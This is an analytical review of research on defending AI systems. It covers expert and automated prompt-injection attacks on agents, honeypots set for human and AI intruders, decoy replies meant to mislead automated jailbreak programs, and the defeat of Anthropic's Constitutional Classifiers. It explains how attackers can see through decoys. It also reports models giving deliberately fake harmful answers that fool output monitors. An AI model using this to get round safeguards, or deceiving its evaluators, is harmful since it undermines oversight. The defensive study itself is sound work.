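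A smaller study shows what programs add to experts' work. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They paid seven experienced red-teamers about $20,000 for 144 hours of work. The experts submitted 2,894 attacks, or one every three minutes, and 386 worked on at least one model. Two automated methods attacked some of the same targets. One used a small model trained to write short suffixes, and the other used AI agents that wrote and revised whole attacks.

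The table shows how many of the 42 banking tasks had at least one successful attack without the image defence. The last column combines the attacks found by people and programs, all replayed on every model.

| Target | Experts alone | Experts and programs together |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 6 |

(The paper reports percentages and says that the pooled results cover 45 tasks, but for these four models the percentages correspond to whole numbers only out of 42.)

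On GPT-5.4 mini, the programs broke 15 tasks that the experts had missed. On Haiku, the experts left only one task unbroken, so the programs could add at most one. Haiku's result depends on an instruction not to ask the user for clarification. With Haiku's default instructions, all the attacks that Zhang and colleagues report trying failed, often because the model asked a question before moving any money.

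Neither program searched for attacks on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Both contributed only attacks developed on weaker models, so their failure to add anything on these two is limited evidence of what they can do. The number of attempts was also small. The agents tried 225 attacks per model for each way of delivering the text, and the trained suffix writer had 200 attempts per task.

With the image defence in place, the experts broke 9 tasks on GPT-5.4 mini and the pooled attacks broke 13. On Haiku the numbers were 3 and 4. Programs and people again found partly different attacks, so a developer who tested the defence with only programs or only people would have overestimated its strength.

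### Testing with old attacks

Many developers test with a collection of attacks that worked on earlier models, rather than with people or a search. In the AgentDojo results above, the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded on 75% of scenarios. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have had a perfect score against the fixed attack on that model.

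A larger or better collection of fixed attacks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues also used seven fixed attacks. From more than 30 candidates that a coding agent had proposed and tested, they chose the seven that worked most consistently across models and tasks. On a broader set of 130 AgentDojo tasks, at least one of the seven succeeded on 1.5% of tasks against Haiku, 0.8% against GPT-5.5 and none against Opus 4.7. On the banking tasks, the experts succeeded on 98% against Haiku, 19% against GPT-5.5 and 14% against Opus 4.7.

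Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 distinct attacks on a model and ten of them work. A random test set of 50 attacks will miss all ten about 60% of the time, and the model will then appear secure. If the developer has successfully trained the model to resist those 50 attacks, it will always appear secure on that test.

An attacker who tries attacks at random has no reason to stay within the test set. With 18 different attempts, the number made by the median Crucible user, the chance of finding at least one working attack is about 17%. With 200, it is about 89%. If 100 people each independently choose 18 attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed. Real attackers repeat one another's ideas, which lowers these chances. They also raise them by learning from failures and concentrating on promising attacks, neither of which is possible with a fixed set.

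Test sets are also worse than random samples because developers train newer models to resist published attacks that worked on older ones. Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition on GPT-5.6 and, after correcting one grading error, found that none succeeded. GPT-Red still succeeded occasionally with new attacks it wrote for the same scenarios. GPT-5.6 seems much more robust than earlier models, but the old attacks alone couldn't have shown how robust, because their success rate had already reached zero.

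Old attacks are still useful for finding obvious failures. If a published attack works, the defence is broken and nobody needs to run a compute-heavy search. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, and Nasr and colleagues argue that even the failure of a strong adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence works. Their own search failed on about nine of the 29 shared scenarios, and people broke those too.

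## Decoys built for human intruders, met by AI agents

Computer intrusion tests behavioural defences more directly than jailbreaking does. Defenders have set traps for human intruders for more than 20 years, and researchers have recently tried similar traps on AI agents. The usual trap is a honeypot, which is a fake machine or service. It has no legitimate use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Planted passwords work the same way. The studies in this section used real people and real agents, whereas Rahman and colleagues' quantal model of where to place decoys was a simulation.

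None of them involves jailbreaks, so they are relevant only by analogy. An intruder takes many small steps through a network, any of which can lead into a trap, whereas a jailbreaker may need only one good reply. The analogy is closest for defences that answer jailbreak attempts with fake harmful content, which the attacker has to tell apart from the real thing.

### Professional red-teamers among decoys

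In the Tularosa study, 139 professional red-teamers each spent a day attacking their own copy of a simulated company network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of them. Every copy had 50 real machines. About half of the participants also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but could not be broken into. Both with and without decoys, the researchers warned roughly half of the participants that there might be deception on the network. They assigned participants at random to the four resulting groups, which had 28 to 35 people each.

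| Group | Successful exploits reported, average | Alerts from one common exploit used on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 1.9 | 0.87 |

(The paper also gives an average of 1.4 exploits for the two decoy groups combined, which doesn't fit the separate averages. The team may have removed different outliers for each comparison.)

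Decoys clearly slowed people down, most of all when people knew about them. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites the study as showing that a warning alone has this effect, but the data don't support that. Without decoys, the warning made no statistically significant difference to any measure of progress. The number of exploits fell from 8.4 to 4.8, but these figures are self-reported and participants varied a great deal. Warned participants took longer to launch their first attack on a real machine (175 minutes compared with 129), but that comparison includes people who faced decoys, and the difference was also not significant (p = 0.072).

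When decoys were present, the warning seems to have led people to look for them. Warned participants touched their first decoy after 12 minutes, compared with 21 for unwarned participants, and aimed attacks at twice as many decoys. Eleven warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned. The researchers attribute the fewer login attempts to slower progress rather than caution, because the warned participants kept setting off decoy alerts throughout the day. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation*, a dissertation that reanalyses the network traffic, also finds decoys more effective when attackers know of them, but it uses the same participants, so it isn't independent confirmation.

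In the decoy groups, 52% of the commands that included a machine's address gave a decoy's address. Half of the machines were decoys, so people did no better than if they had picked machines at random. A perfectly rational attacker that couldn't tell the machines apart would also waste about half of its first attempts, so this part of the defence relies on the attacker's ignorance rather than bad judgement.

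There is also some evidence of bad judgement. Unwarned participants facing decoys produced 3,015 failure messages from the common exploit, nearly three times as many as any other group. The researchers think these people kept retrying because they blamed themselves or their tools. But the difference wasn't statistically significant, and a few stubborn people could account for much of it.

Only one of the 60 people who faced decoys correctly identified any of them, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

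### Triggers for particular biases

Work of this kind led IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, to set up the ReSCIND programme. According to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), it aimed to impede attackers by exploiting known weaknesses in human thinking. One of its projects, GAMBiT, planted "triggers" in a simulated business network, each meant to provoke a particular bias. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results for 61 skilled attackers, who each had two eight-hour days to find and steal valuable data. A first group of 19 met an early set of triggers. The main comparison is between 20 people who met no triggers and 22 who met an improved set.

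The control group aimed 67.8% of its commands at the 13 machines on the route to the data, compared with 49.5% for the trigger group (p = 0.003). The control group also got further into the network than the two trigger groups, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495). Most participants never got past the second of 12 stages. Intrusion alerts on one machine were more frequent with triggers.

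The researchers ran the groups one after another. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025) report that the control sessions ran between November 2024 and January 2025 and the second trigger sessions in February and March. The team also expanded its detection rules for that last round, which alone could have produced more alerts. The diversion of commands is harder to explain this way and is the best evidence that the triggers worked.

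The evidence that the decoys worked by provoking biases is weaker. One of the most effective was a notes file that seemed to contain login details, alongside a description of a slower but more reliable way in. The team intended it to exploit loss aversion, which *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (2025) defines as giving losses more weight than equal gains. A loss-averse attacker would supposedly use the risky password to avoid losing time. But the same team's software for detecting loss aversion treats a preference for less risky actions as the sign of it. Of the 17 people in the first group who came across the file, 12 interacted with it, and an attacker with no biases might well have done the same. Another decoy used fake administrator accounts to exploit the neglect of base rates, but the team found no change in how often people used such accounts.

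A shorter experiment isolated a bias more carefully but found a tiny effect. For *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) ran hacking contests at two conferences. Some versions of the puzzles repeatedly mentioned a web page that had no weakness. In only one of the two puzzles, participants who saw these mentions spent longer on such pages, at 31 seconds compared with 10 seconds for those who didn't (p = 0.016). The extra 21 seconds is not much in a contest lasting about two hours.

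### Missing the signs of a honeypot

Cordeiro and colleagues tested whether AI agents notice honeypots. In their attack program, Rouxii, a language model chooses among fixed probes and then labels each service as real, absent or a honeypot. They tested three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters on eleven combinations of real and fake services, running each combination twelve times. One version of the program showed the model only the raw replies to its probes. The other also pointed out known signs of honeypots in those replies and gave the model a rule for interpreting them. The signs were present in over 99% of cases in both versions.

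With raw replies alone, the models identified 189 of 1,008 honeypots, or 19%. With the extra help they identified 979, or 97%. Two older attack programs, which had no such help, managed 11% and 16%. (The study's 1,544 reports cover all of these programs.)

Missing knowledge seems to limit detection more than framing does, although Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that framing, rather than evidence, is the limit. Without help, the models identified 68% of the fake remote-login services, a common type that their training data probably covers well, but only 11% of the fake industrial services, which imitate equipment such as factory controllers and fuel-tank gauges. A model that doesn't know how a genuine controller would reply can't use the signs that a controller is fake.

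The 97% figure also overstates how much the prompt helps. Every industrial service in the experiment was a honeypot, so a model that called all of them fake would have scored 100%. The only genuine services were for remote login, where the prompt did improve results. Detection rose from 68% to 98%, and false alarms fell from 7 in 142 cases to 1.

PentestGPT, one of the older programs, reached a verdict on only 38% of the honeypots, mostly because its general-purpose tools opened a connection to an industrial honeypot and then waited for a reply that never came. This wasted a lot of time. With its slowest model, a run took about 149 minutes, compared with about five for Rouxii. The delay didn't depend on human pride or frustration, and better tools or a time limit would probably prevent most of it.

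The models didn't always avoid the honeypots they recognised. After a warning that honeypots were present, they still proposed attacking 27% of the services they had labelled as honeypots, or 21% with extra help. Rouxii lets the model sabotage honeypots, so many of these choices may have been deliberate. The same warning led the models with extra help to abandon 40% of their planned attacks, compared with 23% for the others. Some of those attacks were on real services, so a warning can make an AI agent give up useful targets as well as avoid traps.

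### Bait on the attacker's route

Decoys don't work if an attacking agent ignores them. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) put decoys beside a real weakness, a debugging page that leaked a working key to some protected records. In both sessions with decoys, a 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored them, read the key and retrieved the records within six requests. A human intruder might have explored more, but the agent could get the records without doing so.

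Ghifiardi then moved the bait to the leak itself and tested a model with 4 billion parameters in 20 sessions under each of three conditions. With the leak open, the model stole the records every time. It never stole them when the leaking page was removed or served a fake key instead, but in 19 of the fake-key sessions it used the key and the system cut it off. Closing the leak was therefore enough to prevent the theft, and the bait added only detection. Using the key was hardly an error of judgement, since the model had been instructed where to look and had no obvious way to know that the key was fake.

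In a later trial, an agent doing legitimate work already had a valid key, but it fetched the fake one, chose it over the valid one and lost its access. Honeypots depend on honest users having no reason to touch them, so mistakes like this could make them harder to justify for services with many AI customers.

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested bait against stronger attackers. Before any attack, a language model reads a web application's source code and plans fake pages and passwords to suit it. If a visitor takes the bait, or sends an attack to a place the plan marks as risky, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an open-source program running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Criminals and spies were using ARTEX within weeks of its release.

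| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defence | Real application compromised, planned honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

(Nine of ARTEX's honeypot runs on the 40 tasks weren't valid, so the first of its zeros rests on 31 runs.)

In about half of ARTEX's runs against the bait, the defence diverted the attack to the isolated copy, where it succeeded. Part of this protection doesn't depend on deception, because the router also reacts to real attacks on genuine pages. Roh and colleagues didn't test the router without the bait, so the results don't show how much the bait contributed. The router would also treat an attacker who can change identity as a new visitor.

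The attackers' reports are better evidence of deception. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, despite instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to verify them. In five of those reports it correctly called another item a decoy. Roh and colleagues relate this to work by Prinos and colleagues (2026), who found with questionnaires that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. The five reports differ slightly, because ARTEX recognised one fake and believed another. An agent needs better information if it fails to notice a fake, and a program that enforces its own conclusions if it notices the fake but carries on.

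### First impressions and dead ends

To test whether agents share human biases, an experiment has to change only the cue that is supposed to cause the bias. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, did this with ten models that answered questions by searching small collections of documents about invented people and organisations. The tasks did not involve hacking, but an intruder also has to search, and a defender can influence what it finds first.

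To test anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a first impression, the researchers kept the same three documents on the first page of results but swapped the positions of the one supporting the right answer and the one supporting a wrong answer. To test for sunk-cost effects, they began an agent's history with either ten steps down a dead end or ten irrelevant steps of the same length, then checked whether it switched to a productive line of search. In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table shows the harm from each in percentage points, measured as more wrong answers, less switching or lower accuracy.

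| Model | Wrong document first | Dead end in the history | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

(For the two Claude models, the effect of a wrong suggestion was indistinguishable from zero. Claude Fable 5 gave too many missing responses for a reliable estimate.)

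The order of documents affected every model in the table when agents had to search, but it made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models when agents received all the evidence at once. Receiving everything at once was also easier, because the searching agents had only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. Opus 5 never chose the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened the document supporting the right one, but it did so in 43% of the other 142. It stopped too soon, which more tool calls might fix. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the supporting document in 193 of 200 trials and still chose the wrong answer in 69% of them, so more searching might not help it.

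The length of the history alone doesn't explain the effect of dead ends, since only Qwen3-Next switched less often after irrelevant steps than with no history. After a dead end, Qwen3-Next's switching rate fell to 23.5%, while Opus 5 still switched about 85% of the time.

Another control suggests that this isn't the human sunk-cost effect. Psychologists link that effect to personal responsibility for a losing course of action, but Xiao and Yu detected no difference between describing the earlier work as the agent's own and describing it as someone else's. The agents seem to continue the pattern in their history rather than defend an investment. If so, an attacker can remove the problem by deleting the history, as Kritz and colleagues' jailbreaking program does when a strategy keeps failing.

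### One prompt for every copy

Human intruders who learn to spot a decoy improve only themselves, unless they tell others. Everyone running the same AI agent can use the same prompt. If one in 60 people recognises a decoy, as in the Tularosa study, then among 100 intruders fewer than two will. If 100 copies of an agent each recognise a honeypot 19% of the time, and a prompt raises that to 97%, the number that recognise it goes from 19 to 97 at once. (The 19% isn't directly comparable with the Tularosa figure, because Rouxii asked its models to label each service and nobody asked the red-teamers to.)

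The prompt worked in Rouxii because the honeypots were well-known products with published signs. General instructions to verify suspicious finds helped less in ARTEX, which still reported fake secrets in a quarter of its tasks. Xiao and Yu tested a prompt that told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer after a user's wrong suggestion. Accuracy rose by 30.1 points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though that model opened more of the contrary evidence. A prompt that corrects every copy of one model may therefore make another model worse, so the attacker would have to test it on each model.

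Uniformity also helps the defender, because bait that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on most of the others until someone changes the prompt. The fake key worked in 19 of 20 sessions. Agents also have habits that a prompt may not remove. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found in *Say Shibboleth* that agents told to conceal which model they run on still write in ways that help identify it.

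How long a decoy lasts therefore depends on how quickly defenders replace it. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide scan that found 7,605 honeypots, 27% of which had gone without an update for 31 months. Any agent with a list of known signs would recognise many of those. Roh and colleagues' planner, by contrast, typically produced new decoys for an application in 7 to 16 minutes, for about $2. A list of signs from old honeypots may not help much against such decoys, unless they also share recognisable patterns. Neither team tested whether an agent that had learned the signs of one set of generated decoys could recognise the next set.

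## False successes that mislead automated attackers

A developer can mislead automated attackers by answering a forbidden request with a decoy, a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. Attack programs such as PAIR use a judge to decide when to stop and which prompts to build on. If the judge scores the decoy as a success, the program may stop with nothing useful or keep refining a prompt that never worked. A plain refusal doesn't mislead the program in this way, because judges recognise refusals easily.

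### ProAct

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ProAct. It acts only when the target model refuses a request or a separate filter flags one. A language model then writes a fake reply from a short summary of the topic. It doesn't see the request itself, which lowers the risk that it will produce something harmful. Another model stands in for the attacker's judge and returns the fake with comments until the fake passes or the attempts run out. Many of the fakes consist of a confident introduction followed by a block of Base64, Morse code or emoji that supposedly contains the instructions.

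The team tested ProAct on six models, from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-5-mini, with four collections of harmful requests. PAIR, TAP and a third program called DAGR attacked with single messages, and X-Teaming held whole conversations. These are the average success rates over the 24 combinations of model and collection:

| Attack | Without ProAct | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 0.6% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
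| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

ProAct does nothing about attacks that never provoke a refusal, which may be why X-Teaming still succeeds so often. Adding a filter that blocks harmful replies gives ProAct more chances to act. On HarmBench requests to GPT-4.1-mini, X-Teaming succeeded 77% of the time with no defence, 14% with the filter alone, 13% with ProAct alone and 1% with both. Zhao and colleagues explain that a blocking filter has to catch every attempt, whereas a decoy can end the search after one catch. Adding the filter didn't help against DAGR, which succeeded on 39% of the same requests with both defences and 31% with ProAct alone.

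The success rates are hard to interpret because they come from the attack programs' own reports, and ProAct works by making those reports wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was also both the attacker's judge and the stand-in judge on which ProAct tested its fakes. A stronger judge might not help the attacker much, though. GPT-5 rated 100 of the fakes at an average of 4.52 out of 5 for compliance, compared with 4.80 from GPT-4.1-mini.

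Zhao and colleagues also argue that refusals help an attacker. Among PAIR attacks that got past an input filter, 12% succeeded on the first step, 36% by the third and all by the fifth. But because this sample includes only successful attacks, the cumulative share has to reach 100% eventually, and it would rise even for a program that ignored refusals, as Best-of-N does.

### The share of apparent successes that are real

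Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, give a mathematical argument for replacing refusals with decoys. They assume that a fraction q of the target's replies would be harmful without a filter. The filter misses a harmful reply with probability β_D and wrongly flags a harmless one with probability α_D. The attacker's judge misses a real success with probability β_A and wrongly accepts an ordinary harmless reply with probability α_A. They also assume that the filter's errors are independent of the judge's, given whether the reply is harmful.

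If the developer blocks flagged replies, the judge sees refusals and rejects them all. It can then accept only replies that the filter let through, and these are either real successes (R) or ordinary mistakes (F):

$$R = q\,\beta_D(1-\beta_A), \qquad F = (1-q)(1-\alpha_D)\,\alpha_A$$

If the developer sends decoys instead, the judge also accepts a fraction γ of the flagged replies, which adds a third term:

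$$M = \gamma\,[\,q(1-\beta_D) + (1-q)\,\alpha_D\,]$$

The share of accepted replies that are real is η = R/(R + F + M), with M equal to zero under blocking. The attacker has time to check only K of them. Given enough queries to supply K candidates, the chance that at least one is real is

$$1-(1-\eta)^K$$

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 replies, 1% would be harmful without a filter. The filter misses 5% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The judge misses 10% of real successes and wrongly accepts 0.1% of ordinary harmless replies. Of the 1,000 harmful replies, 50 get past the filter and the judge recognises 45. Of the 99,000 harmless replies, 98,010 get past the filter and the judge accepts 98. The filter replaces the other 1,940 replies with decoys, and the judge accepts half of them, or 970, as successes.

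| | Blocking | Decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes accepted | 45 | 45 |
| Ordinary harmless replies accepted | 98 | 98 |
| Decoys accepted | 0 | 970 |
| Share of accepted replies that are real | 31.5% | 4.0% |
| Chance that five checks find a real one | 85% | 19% |

Putting the error rates straight into the formula for η gives the same shares, 0.315 and 0.040.

Both columns have 45 real successes, but decoys make the attacker check about 25 candidates for each one instead of about three. An attacker willing to make 46 checks would be back at 85%.

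Soosahabi and Namsani conclude that, under blocking, an attacker's success can approach certainty as queries grow. This is their worst case, in which q is 1 and every prompt would work without the filter. Anything other than a refusal is then a real success, so one check is enough. With the same error rates, each attempt succeeds 4.5% of the time, and 100 independent attempts succeed 99% of the time. In the example above, more queries can't raise the attacker's chances above 85%, because the judge's ordinary mistakes use up some of the five checks.

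With decoys, even the worst case has a limit below certainty:

$$1-\left(1+\frac{\beta_D(1-\beta_A)}{\gamma(1-\beta_D)}\right)^{-K}$$

For the same error rates, this is 36% with five checks. But the limit applies to a single round of the search, and attack programs usually run several. In the first example, ten independent rounds with five checks each would find a real success about 87% of the time. The limit is therefore on how much the attacker can check, and an attacker willing to run more rounds can exceed it.

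### Tests with complete attack programs

Soosahabi and Namsani's decoys open in a cooperative tone, continue with a harmless passage generated from the request's shuffled words, and end with a follow-up question. On average, six judges accepted between 43% and 98% of these decoys. Even answers consisting only of punctuation can fool a judge. GPT-4o accepted them up to 35% of the time in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

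The team then ran three attack programs on 50 harmful requests against Vicuna-13B and a small Llama 3 model with its refusals removed. Llama Guard flagged harmful replies, and the system replaced them with a refusal or a decoy. The table gives the number of requests on which each program reported a success, followed by the number of real successes.

| Attack and target | Blocking: claimed, real | Decoys: claimed, real |
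|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 8, 5 | 43, 0 |
| PAIR, Llama 3 | 12, 5 | 47, 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Vicuna | 23, 10 | 48, 0 |
| GPTFuzz, Llama 3 | 22, 10 | 48, 1 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Vicuna | 6, 3 | 5, 0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Llama 3 | 13, 8 | 26, 0 |

These results are easier to interpret than ProAct's because the researchers verified the claimed successes. Two language models classified every claim that wasn't based on a decoy, and a person settled their disagreements. PAIR and GPTFuzz mostly failed by stopping early. On Vicuna, GPTFuzz stopped after 7 attempts on average instead of 38.

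AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects strategies as it runs, seldom stopped early on Vicuna but still had no real successes. Soosahabi and Namsani suggest that the decoys misled its choice of strategies. That is plausible, but AutoDAN-Turbo had only three real successes on Vicuna under blocking, so the drop to zero could be due to chance.

An attacker can sometimes learn even from an unreliable judge. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026), judges overstated attack success by up to 213% compared with human raters, but an attacker trained on such a judge still made real gains. Decoys should hinder learning more than ordinary judging errors do, because they reward exactly the prompts that the filter catches. An attacker that learns from them will tend to write more of those prompts.

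### Attackers who expect decoys

An obvious response is to use a judge that looks for fakes. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, had an uncensored model write replies that sound harmful but are of little practical use. Four standard judges flagged 84% to 95% of these fakes as harmful. A stronger judge with instructions to look for fakes flagged only 36%, but it also recognised only 78% of the really harmful replies. In the worked example, replacing one of the standard judges (HarmBench's classifier) with this one would raise the real share of accepted replies from about 2.5% to 4.7%. (Some of the fakes weren't entirely useless. Human raters gave them 1.5 out of 4 for practical value, compared with 3.4 for the harmful replies.)

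An attacker can also combine several judges. Soosahabi and Namsani calculated the effect of requiring a reply to score above a threshold with at least three or four of six judges. The last two columns give the worst-case limit on success when the attacker makes five checks.

| Rule | Decoys accepted | Real successes missed | Limit if filter misses 5% | Limit if filter misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
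| 3 of 6 above 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 29% | 7% |
| 3 of 6 above 0.9 | 31% | 8% | 52% | 14% |
| 4 of 6 above 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 24% |
| 4 of 6 above 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 88% | 39% |

The paper describes this as a trade-off, since a stricter rule discards more real successes. It is a very good trade for the attacker, because moving from the loosest rule to the strictest loses 15 percentage points of real successes but triples the limit, from 29% to 88%. Against an attacker using the strictest rule, a filter that misses fewer harmful replies protects the developer better than the decoys do.

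The table may understate the attacker's difficulty, because the harmful replies in it were plain, direct answers that judges recognise easily. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that three general-purpose models recognised only 6% to 65% of the harmful replies in a set of 596 labelled by people. Extra judges may also make the same mistakes as each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) took replies to real attacks that one judge had already called harmful and asked four others to separate the true cases from the false. The four did only slightly better than chance, and averaging their scores didn't clearly help. The test deliberately used difficult cases, but an attacker who uses a second judge to check the first faces the same ones.

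Soosahabi and Namsani also ran PAIR with a judge whose instructions said that the target might return cooperative but useless decoys, which should be scored low. When the judge reported a success, the program sent the prompt three more times and required at least two of the new replies to pass. On Vicuna, this version had two real successes in 50 requests with decoys in place, compared with five under blocking. That difference is too small to show that the decoys still prevented jailbreaks, but 35 of the 37 successes the judge reported were still decoys.

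Repeating the test helps little unless the judge already rejects most decoys. Ordinary PAIR's judge accepted 85% of them in the earlier measurements. If its errors were independent, a decoy would pass the first test and then at least two of three repeats about 80% of the time. If the judge accepted only 20% of decoys, this would happen about 2% of the time.

An attack program could also save every candidate instead of stopping at the first. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends a similar approach to researchers, because collecting several apparent successes for each request gives more reliable results. Someone then has to check the candidates. If each check takes two minutes, finding a real success in the worked example takes about 50 minutes instead of six, which wouldn't deter a determined attacker. But checking advice about making a chemical might require an expert or a laboratory, which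 would make 25 checks a serious obstacle.

Some attackers can check whether an attack really succeeded with almost no effort. A program can run a piece of code to check whether it works, and someone who tricks an AI agent into transferring money can see whether the money arrives. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude such cases from their model. ProAct's encoded fakes may also be easy to expose, because a program can decode Base64 instantly and check whether it contains anything.

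An attacker who knows about the decoys could also collect them. A blunt request for something harmful will nearly always trigger the filter, so the reply is almost certainly a decoy. With enough of these replies, the attacker could train a classifier to recognise other decoys. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Soosahabi and Namsani report testing this. The developer could respond by changing the style of the decoys, as network defenders have to do with old honeypots.

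Some models produce fakes without any added system. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* found that some frontier models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong, and that this fooled every output-based monitor tested. The paper also reports that simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations could detect the fakes reliably. Outside attackers and independent safety testers can't see those activations, so the testers may report jailbreaks that never happened.

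### A behavioural defence aimed at machines

Decoys are a behavioural defence because they depend on a predictable error by the attacker's judge. The fraction γ measures that error, much as λ measures an attacker's errors in a patrol game. Any γ above zero keeps the limiting probability below 1, but the attacker chooses the judge and can bring γ close to zero.

A patrol tuned to a confused attacker leaves a target exposed to a rational one. Decoys are less fragile in this respect. If an attacker recognises every one, γ is zero, M disappears from the formula, and the attacker does exactly as well as against ordinary refusals. A developer therefore loses little by adding decoys to a good filter, but one who relaxes the filter because the decoys seem to be working could lose a lot.

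Machines are also more likely than people to make this error. Simko and colleagues' human raters gave the fakes 1.5 out of 4 for making sense, compared with 3.7 for the harmful replies, so a person would often notice something wrong. Having a person check the results of an automated search can prevent many of these errors, but it takes the person's time.

A decoy may contain real help. When Soosahabi and Namsani told an uncensored model to write misleading replies, some of the replies that a judge scored highest were harmful. Building the text from shuffled words avoided this. Simko and colleagues trained the target model itself to prefer useless answers when its other defences fail, which can work even if no filter notices the attack. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, this lowered the average attack success rate in three of four combinations of model and defence, but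 raised it from 47% to 55% for Llama-3 8B with Circuit Breakers.

### Honest users who get a decoy

A wrongly flagged user who gets a refusal at least knows to rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If a nurse asks about a dangerous dose and gets a decoy, however, she receives a confident reply with nothing reliable in it. With ProAct, the reply may also be presented as instructions for something the user never wanted.

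Most decoys could go to people like this. Suppose one in 1,000 of a service's replies would be harmful if left unfiltered, and its filter has the error rates from the worked example. Out of a million replies, the filter would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so 91% of the decoys would replace harmless replies.

There is little evidence on how these defences affect honest users. ProAct left two models' scores unchanged on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but ordinary instructions seldom trigger refusals. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports good helpfulness scores in harmless conversations for models with a similar defence, but its table lists no undefended models for comparison. Neither test focuses on the innocent but suspicious-looking requests that filters misjudge. Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study honest users, and accept that a clear refusal may sometimes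 be necessary.

One proposal is to send decoys only after repeated malicious prompts. If false alarms were independent, an honest user would trigger three in a row once in a million times. In practice, someone who works with poisons or computer viruses will trigger them repeatedly. An attacker who opens a new account for every few attempts may also never trigger enough alarms to get a decoy.

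## Classifiers that withstood people and were beaten by an algorithm

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, are among the most heavily tested filters. People attacked them for thousands of hours and rarely got through. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that its automated attack program had beaten them for $330 in query costs. Among the cases in this report, this is the most direct test of whether a safeguard that withstands people is fragile against automation.

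*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original system. Its designers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, but helping to purify restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model without safety training then writes many questions and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The designers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the reply as the model writes it and cuts it off if it seems likely to turn out harmful. Machines wrote the harmful examples, but people invented many of the jailbreak styles that disguise them.

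The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training needs a reliable answer at each one, which a universal jailbreak provides. Without one, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps has a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of getting all ten.

### Two trials with people

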